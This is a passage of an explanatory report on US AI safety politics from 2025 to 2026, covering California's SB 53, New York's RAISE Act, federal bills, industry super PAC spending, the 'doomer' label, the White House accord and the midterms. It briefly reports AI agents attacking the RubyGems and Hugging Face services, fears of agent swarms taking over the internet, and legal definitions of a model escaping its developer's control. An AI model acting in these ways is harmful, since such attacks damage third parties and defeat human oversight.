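In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed a fairly strong version in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). An amended version, which copies much of SB 53, replaced it in March 2026 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

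| | SB 53, signed September 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
| What they must publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model | A safety and security protocol, with redactions | Same as SB 53, but the framework must go into detail |
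| Releasing a dangerous model | No ban | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

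SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

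Wiener left most of the disputed parts of SB 1047 out of SB 53. The newer bill does not require developers to have a safety plan before training, a way to shut a model down or an annual audit. It also caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model cost $100 million in computing could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation.

A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to publish a required document, misleads people about the risks, fails to report an incident, or ignores its own framework. Releasing a dangerous model does not by itself break the law, so a company with a lax framework can legally release one if it is honest about what it is doing.

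Both laws are moderate proposals. One clause of the amended RAISE Act is a registration requirement, though it resembles licensing. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law does not let the state reject it because a model is dangerous.

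### SB 53's opponents

Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions: legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state senate passed an earlier version 37–0 and the final one 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

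The same committee analysis quotes at length from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. The groups thanked him for his recent changes but objected to particular clauses. They wrote that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive, and that companies should have 60 days to fix a violation before the state could punish them. They also wrote that a developer might not know all the facts about an accident within 15 days, and they worried that hackers could steal the risk summaries companies had to send to the state.

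The quoted passages don't contain "doomer" or any insult to Wiener. The groups complained that the bill was too lenient on small developers, and warned of "very real risks posed by small but malicious models". A lobbyist who argues that a safety bill misses some of the dangerous models can't easily call its author a doomer. The complaint was fair, since a small company can build a powerful model, but extending the bill to small companies would have created the burden on start-ups that opponents of SB 1047 had feared.

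Opponents could have used the committee's language and the bill's list of supporters to campaign more harshly against it. The committee quoted the 2023 extinction statement and compared AI to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which floods a house because it follows its orders too well. The bill's registered supporters included the Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute, along with labor unions, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction.

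But the loud campaign of 2024 did not return. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that companies mostly took their complaints about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws to Wiener's office, not to the opinion pages. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who supports regulation, suspected that OpenAI's real goal was to "make the number of bills go down".

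Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, found that AI companies opposed even this modest bill because they saw it as a first step toward heavier regulation, which is not the same as a ban. The legislature gave them some reason to expect later laws by writing in SB 53 that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller companies' models become dangerous.

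Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. Li and her two co-leaders welcomed the law in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Sacks's attack on Anthropic, which had supported the bill, came two weeks after the signing.

The attacks may have been milder because the bill was milder too. But SB 53 also followed the advice of Newsom's own experts, which made it awkward to call the bill the work of a fringe movement. It mostly required what large developers already did, and companies that expected Congress to override state laws had less reason to fight each one in public.

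### The RAISE Act's opponents

The June version of the RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 because it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. But it omitted the shutdown requirement that had been so contentious in California. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that Bores had also dropped third-party audits after talking to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

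Some opponents were much ruder about this bill than anyone had been about SB 53. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reports that Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it "yet another stupid, stupid state level AI bill" that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Midha insulted the bill, not Bores, and did not call anyone a doomer.

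The formal objections were more polite. In a June 10 letter to the legislature's leaders, the AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers, warned that the bill would undermine New York's role as a hub for AI (AI Alliance, 2025). The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and investors including Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that it supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but that this bill and others went much too far (City & State New York, 2025). Chamber of Progress told the governor that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale".

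The most useful criticism came from Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, which objected that the attorney general would have great discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable" risk. A developer could test a model carefully, release it, and find out only in court that the state considered the risk unreasonable. The usual defense is that courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, but those courts can draw on many earlier cases, and there were none about frontier models.

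Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network had spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, and had signed lobbying contracts worth over $250,000. Some of its Facebook advertisements called the RAISE Act bad for start-ups and gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. On X, it warned that overregulation could "wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". The advertisements that Transformer describes are about jobs and innovation, not doomers. The claim about start-ups was misleading because the bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing, though start-ups that build on those developers' models might have been affected indirectly.

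Bores compared the companies' tactics to those of tobacco and oil companies. He said he had sent the leading AI companies an early draft of the bill a year before. He also said some venture capital groups in California had declined to suggest edits and then paid to defeat the bill.

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original bill on December 19 after legislators had agreed to amend it. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", a legal objection similar to the Reason Foundation's. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026,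 and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Two federal bills

In September 2025 senators introduced two bills that were stronger in some ways than either state law. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile powers. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models, and could not release a model unless they did. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

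This is a testing rule, since a developer that cooperated could release its model without passing the tests. But the bill also requires the department to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, which could include nationalization. An opponent who said the senators were at least considering a government takeover of some AI development could quote this bill as evidence, but not SB 53.

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products, so people harmed by a system could sue its developer in federal court for a defective design or a failure to warn. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. The senators were responding largely to parents who said that chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. "Doomer" is a poor description of the bill's supporters, because they need not believe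 that AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

Developers could reasonably object that it is hard to say what makes a chatbot defective when it answers every user differently. But neither bill set off a public fight like the ones in California and New York, probably because Congress was unlikely to pass them soon. In July 2026, CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) still described Congress as unlikely to finish any AI legislation that year.

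### Leading the Future picks a target

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a network of super PACs with more than $100 million in initial funding. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. It followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, which had spent heavily in the 2024 elections to help candidates who supported the industry.

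Bores was then running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. He was a plausible critic of the industry because he had worked in it, at the data-analysis company Palantir and then at start-ups, and had a master's degree in machine learning. On November 17, Leading the Future named him as its first target. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reports that the group's leaders said he had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that the group first promised to spend "millions" against him and raised that to at least $10 million three weeks later.

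"Ideological" attacks Bores's motive by implying that he cared more about a doctrine than about safety. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, was more explicit when he talked to a political reporter that month. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) paraphrases him as saying that Bores was acting as a "catspaw" of the effective altruism movement. This charge is related to "doomer" but does not use the word, and in Weigel's account Vlasto did not say that Bores or the movement wanted to ban AI. But the charge presents a legislator as the agent of a movement, when he could have had his own reasons for writing a bill about safety plans. Bores replied, "It sounds like they're searching for a boogeyman."

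The group's best-known advertisement against Bores attacked him for his time at Palantir rather than for his AI legislation. Palantir supplied technology to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations, and Bores answered that he had left the company over that work. The attack was odd for a group whose donors included Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, but Democratic primary voters in Manhattan were likely to care about deportations.

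Meanwhile, the group's nonprofit arm ran 30-second advertisements aimed at policymakers. Weigel describes their message as a call for lawmakers to set some AI standards that would protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. The nonprofit did not accuse anybody in these advertisements of exaggerating the danger.

None of these messages called Bores a doomer, though some of the campaign's many other mailers and online advertisements may have used the word or mentioned effective altruism. Super PACs did apply the word to the AI safety community as a whole.

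By July 2026 the group had come to support the final RAISE Act, and Vlasto cited this support to deny that the group opposed state laws. According to CNBC, it had opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. That version would have banned the release of dangerous models and set penalties ten times as high, so the group had a real disagreement with him about how strict a safety law should be. This is hard to guess from the charge that he was a catspaw.

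### The June 2026 primary

Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million on attack advertisements by April, according to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, written by a supporter. The group eventually spent about $8 million. Super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules spent about $19 million to help Bores. Roughly $12 million of that came from Public First Action, a network with ties to Anthropic.

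*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) oversimplifies the race by treating it as a fight between two companies. Brockman gave to Leading the Future, but so did Andreessen Horowitz and others. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million but restricted it to educating the public about AI policy, a spokesman for the network told CNBC. Even so, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so his side had the money to respond to the industry's spending.

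Bores lost narrowly on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who got 39% of the vote in a five-person race. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

People on each side drew different lessons from the result:

- Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had helped campaign for SB 1047, said that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).
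- Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown that it could raise money.
- Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, replied that "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."
- Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher could prove worse for the industry.

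Ball's and Carson's remarks both come from Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, as does Kovacevich's reply.

Calvin's argument is plausible but hard to test. Little-known candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn their names, and $19 million of supportive advertising would have helped Bores with or without a backlash. Bores's loss, which Kovacevich points to, doesn't show that the attacks worked. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was expected to win and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. The result also doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety laws, since Lasher had co-sponsored the same law as Bores.

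In its election-night statement, Leading the Future called for "strong and smart guardrails" on AI and did not mention Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign of that kind. Its record of supporting candidates looks better, with 25 of the 28 it had backed winning their primaries by early July. Kovacevich pointed out, however, that AI groups mostly back incumbents, who usually win anyway.

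Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, won the nomination for a state Senate seat on the same day as the New York primary. He won even though the White House, held by his own party, had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill. He had campaigned against AI super PAC money.

### An insult for people who already knew it

Sacks published his attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" on X less than two weeks before Leading the Future named Bores. His readers included many investors, engineers and officials who had heard the word "doomer" for years. Vlasto made the charge about effective altruism to a political reporter, but Leading the Future talked to voters about deportations.

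The most likely reason is that "doomer" needs too much explaining. A voter who has never heard of e/acc or p(doom) may not know what a doomer is, or why being one is bad. The word might even have helped Bores by telling voters that he worries about AI, since an NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

Another possible explanation is that Leading the Future avoided "doomer" because it wanted to avoid the subject of AI. Super PACs often attack candidates on whatever will hurt them most, regardless of what their donors care about. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in a survey by Blue Rose Research, so an advertisement about a candidate's views on AI might not have moved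 many votes.

The word's effect on officials is harder to judge. Sacks and Krishnan used it themselves, so they presumably thought it would persuade some readers, in government or outside it. But the trade groups that wrote to legislators in California and to New York's governor argued about deadlines, costs and definitions. A legislator can amend a clause in response to such a letter, as Wiener did several times, but can do little with a claim that a bill's supporters are doomers.

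Kovacevich said Leading the Future was also warning politicians that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. The group's promise to spend $10 million conveyed that clearly enough, regardless of its advertisements or what it called Bores.

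## The President and the midterm elections, 2026

On January 21, 2026, David Sacks told the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, that the United States could lose the AI race because Americans were too gloomy about the technology. He feared a "fit of pessimism" and spoke of a "self-inflicted injury". His examples were Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers and the prospect of 1,200 different AI laws in the states (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Bove calls the outlook Sacks criticized the "AI doomer mindset", but the remarks he quotes from Sacks do not include the word "doomer".

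The two examples have little in common. A moratorium would stop construction, while a law like California's SB 53 lets a company build any model it likes if it publishes and follows a safety plan. Sacks did not accuse state legislators of wanting a moratorium, so he did not merge the two, but "pessimism" is vague enough to cover both. The pessimism was not confined to Democrats, since Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had asked for limits on data centers a month earlier.

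Sacks told Americans in January that they were wrong about AI, and by September the President was telling them that they were the victims of a hoax.

### The warnings of September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". By the second week of September, his warning had spread widely on social media. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher who put the odds of extinction at over 10%, backed him up, saying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Both quotations appear in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), a hostile account of what followed.

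That week, Anthropic said it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have produced biological weapons. On September 11, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before their July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay asking for slower development of AI. His main reasons, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports, were that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents could do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure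 should justify recklessness". He asked the government to help with international coordination, and he put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public that year. Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight.

A slowdown goes further than a reporting rule, but companies would still develop AI during it, so Amodei and Altman had not become advocates of a ban. They also ran two of the companies that had done the most to speed up AI development, which made them unlikely targets for an attack on people hostile to the technology.

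### The "Hoax Buster"

President Trump first answered on September 13, while at a golf tournament in Ireland. He said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. The next day he posted about AI repeatedly on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", and called himself the "Hoax Buster". He also wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and that only China was happy about it.

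Later that day Trump called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, the conference of the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured thousands of executives, investors and founders that "the robots will not be taking over".

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes all this in his own words as a war on "AI doomers". In the posts and remarks Basu quotes, Trump makes the related charges of "hoax" and "conspiracy" but does not use the word "doomer".

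Sacks had already suggested a conspiracy. The week before, as the warnings spread, he and his co-hosts had suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" (a military term for an operation to manipulate people's beliefs) tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested on September 16 that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated".

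The Pentagon also attacked effective altruism. In mid-September it posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the country would remain "AI DOMINANT". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes two senior officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission", apparently referring to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which it had tried to label a security risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

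### How the charge had changed

In August 2025 Sacks had argued that doomers' forecasts were wrong, and in October he had accused Anthropic of frightening people for profit. An opponent can test the first claim against events and the second against the company's accounts. The new charge was that people were secretly working together to spread alarm and hurt the country or the President. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, which gave people who accepted the comparison a reason to dismiss Amodei's essay without reading it.

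Sacks had already implied an organized interest with his earlier phrase, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", but his evidence then was about donations, which people can look up. A claim that somebody arranged Coxon's resignation needs evidence about Coxon, such as messages between him and the supposed organizers. Several people in the industry spoke up within a few days of each other, but that timing is not enough evidence, because they had all just read about the same cyberattacks and some were answering one another in public.

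The companies did coordinate to some extent, and fairly openly. Amodei suggested that the biggest AI firms should be allowed to moderate their pace together. Wimbish and Dayen cite a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up an organization to write standards for the industry. A critic could reasonably ask who would benefit from this coordination, but it does not show that any of the companies had faked their fears.

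*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post in which Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant the question as a reason for suspicion, but it fits badly with his own adviser's claim a year earlier that Anthropic wanted regulation in order to capture the market. Regulation that bankrupted the leading AI companies could not also protect them from rivals. Both claims could be true if the companies wanted weak rules and risked getting strong ones, but that would depend on the particular rule, which neither man discussed.

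Trump also partly conceded in his posts that AI companies need watching. He wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, a harsher measure than anything in SB 53, which does not let California block a model. Trump therefore disagreed with the sponsors of moderate bills partly about who should control AI companies and whether that control should be written down.

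Trump's main argument against a slowdown was about China. He claimed that its leader, Xi Jinping, had recently declared that his government would put no obstacles in AI's way, but he did not say where Xi had said this. If that is China's policy, the United States would lose ground to China by slowing down alone, which is a serious objection to Amodei. Altman had tried to address this objection by asking for international coordination, which Trump also rejected.

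The attack on effective altruism drew the debate further away from what AI might do. Forlini points out that the movement made a convenient target: in a 2024 survey of its members, 70% leaned left, about 69% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32, and some members have advocated open borders. She argues that opponents of regulation were using a culture war to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it could turn into legislation. That is her reading of their motives, but the slogan supports it, because "Americanism" does not address any claim about what AI might do. Officials were right that the movement has influence at the leading AI companies, where many believers in effective altruism work on safety, but they said less about people who shared its worries and had never joined it.

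The administration also had interests at stake. Stocks slipped on the morning of September 14 because slower data center construction would mean fewer orders for chips and building materials. Shares in AI companies had been holding up the market, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away.

Vice President JD Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. On September 15, however, Josh Hawley, a Republican, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then, "panic" had become a common word for the episode in headlines, including those of articles that took the warnings seriously.

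### Suspicion from the left

Wimbish and Dayen also made related charges in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, and were nearly as scornful as Trump. They wrote that Coxon's statement had triggered "mass panic", which they called the worst possible setting for sound policy, and their headline accused congressional Democrats of "hysterics".

They suspected the motive was money, because Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' funds very quickly and a slowdown might rescue their finances. They also thought that if the government let the largest companies agree on a pace, it would create a cartel. When Amodei said on television that the government and the public needed "a stake" in AI, they took him to be asking for taxpayers' money.

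The worry about a cartel is reasonable, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. But the companies' stated reason for coordinating is also plausible, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. A government could get the same slowdown by imposing one rule on all of them, without the companies negotiating with each other.

The financial motive is harder to judge. Altman gave up a chance to raise a great deal of money when he put off a share sale, which would be odd if OpenAI were short of money. But a sale would also have required OpenAI to disclose its finances to investors. Anthropic went ahead with its plans to sell shares, and its prospectus describes scenarios in which advanced AI kills humanity. That could mean the company sincerely believes in the danger, though lawyers also include remote risks in prospectuses to protect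 companies from lawsuits.

Sacks and The American Prospect agreed that executives were exploiting fear, but Sacks wanted fewer rules, while Wimbish and Dayen wanted officials to use existing laws. In their subheading, Wimbish and Dayen ask why anyone should panic when that option exists.

### The accord

On September 29, Trump, several members of his Cabinet and Speaker Johnson had lunch at the White House with the heads of the main AI companies. The guests included Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and Amodei, whom Trump had attacked by name two weeks earlier. Trump and the executives signed the resulting agreement, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the title of the published text as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

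The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and listed steps for doing so. Johnson described the accord's contents as "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review". *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) summarizes them as voluntary safeguards, company-led testing and third-party reviews in place of new federal mandates. Trump said the companies would "self-police", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Scripps News, 2026).

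The commitments are voluntary, so a company that abandons them breaks no new federal law. When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The document does say that turning these steps into "laws or regulations" may make sense in time.

### The bill that one senator stopped

Earlier the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would do the following:

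- create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers
- make developers of frontier models give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release
- make them put safety plans in place
- make them report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security.

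This is a moderate proposal. It resembles the laws of California and New York, but the board makes it stronger than either. Its strength would depend on what happened to a model that failed the standards. If the board could keep such a model off the market, the bill would come close to licensing.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standards to deal with "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws" by preempting those laws. He also warned Congress not to legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

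When Cruz stopped a safety bill two weeks after the President's posts, he talked about its text, its procedure and the states. In the remarks Roll Call quotes, he did not call anybody a doomer or accuse Warner of spreading panic. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In 2025 he had called far weaker measures a wolf in sheep's clothing.

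His complaint about haste had some merit. The bill did not yet have a number, and unanimous consent would have passed it without a recorded vote. Warner had said beforehand that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that every senator he had talked to thought Congress needed to act. But the alternative was moving slowly. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, had reported that morning that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Since one objection was enough to block Warner's request, its failure does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

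Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored it, made the best argument against relying on the accord. He asked whether companies approaching the biggest share offerings in history would restrain themselves rather than maximize the value of those offerings. His argument applies to any company whose safety tests might delay a product that investors are waiting for, even if everyone involved is honest, and people can accept it without believing that AI will cause human extinction.

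Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). He expected Congress to stay away until after the November 3 election.

### Had the administration conceded anything?

The accord contains part of what sponsors of moderate bills had sought. The clearest example is outside review, which SB 1047 would have required and legislators cut from SB 53. The President has now signed an accord that includes external reviews and says such steps might one day become law. It is hard to see why companies should have outsiders examine their models if every bad thing people say about AI is a hoax.

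Trump may have meant that AI would not take over the world, while accepting that it could help hackers or terrorists. That would make the two positions consistent, since a government can want tests for those risks without believing in a takeover. But many sponsors of moderate bills had drawn the same distinction about their own bills and were attacked anyway.

The administration did not accept compulsion, which was the main point of those bills. One of Scott Wiener's reasons for legislating in 2024 was that companies can break their promises, and the accord is another set of promises. The accord may still be useful, since a company that breaks a public commitment to the President risks his anger, and he had already shown he would act against a company he disliked. Such enforcement depends on his mood and would end when he left office.

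A minority of Republicans wanted more regulation. On the day of the accord, Hawley argued in The Washington Post for mandatory testing of models before release, citing national security. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was more cautious and suggested a certification scheme that would start with rules the industry thought it could accept.

### Where the money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Both networks had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

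Most of the money went into the primaries. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million there, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores's race. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centers. That month, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

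Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network had just over $20 million left at the end.

In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost, which suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than which side of the AI debate paid for the advertisements. Public First, however, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

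Democrats did very well everywhere and won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centers helped them. It may have, but voters were also unhappy about prices, corruption and Trump. With Democratic gains that large, many Republicans who supported AI would have lost even if nobody had mentioned AI.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1, "AI Skeptic", to 5, "AI Booster", and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. Without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters, readers can't tell whether support for AI contributed to the losses. The figure may only reflect how common boosters were among Republicans in Congress. By Newsweek's scores, the two parties were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security,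 and differed sharply only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Success rates can also mislead. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races called by the next morning in which cryptocurrency or AI super PACs had spent money. Their side lost nine. Most of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency, so the count is a poor guide to AI money alone. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains how a super PAC can inflate its record by backing favorites. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

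The ballot measures on data centers are clearer evidence because voters could oppose a data center without voting for a Democrat. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures, but they were deciding about construction near their homes, and some may have had no opinion about incident reports.

Andrews's advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline", a nickname that, unlike "doomer", needed no explaining to voters. The advertisements used it to present Graham as a puppet of the President who cared more about his data center than about the cost of living.

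### Wiener goes to Congress

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that he beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed. Pelosi opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

The Democratic wave can't explain Wiener's win over Chan, who is also a Democrat. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* presents Wiener mainly as the legislator who got an AI safety law passed. But his constituents knew him for much else after his years as their state senator, so his victory is weak evidence that they wanted AI regulated. It does show that a politician could write the country's most fiercely contested AI bill, have opponents call it the work of a doomsday movement, and still be elected to Congress in the city where many of those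 opponents work.

### Republicans after the election

Two days after the vote, Sean Spicer, a press secretary in Trump's first term, told Republicans in the Washington Examiner that they had lost ground on AI safety. *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) proposes writing the accord into law before the 2028 election. Spicer could propose this without breaking with Trump because the accord itself raised the possibility.

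Newsweek called the losing side "boosters", and Chow called it "pro-acceleration groups". Both terms are milder than "doomer", but they also sort people by their attitude to AI. Because these articles covered an industry's defeat, they are weak evidence of whether officials and investors had stopped using "doomer".

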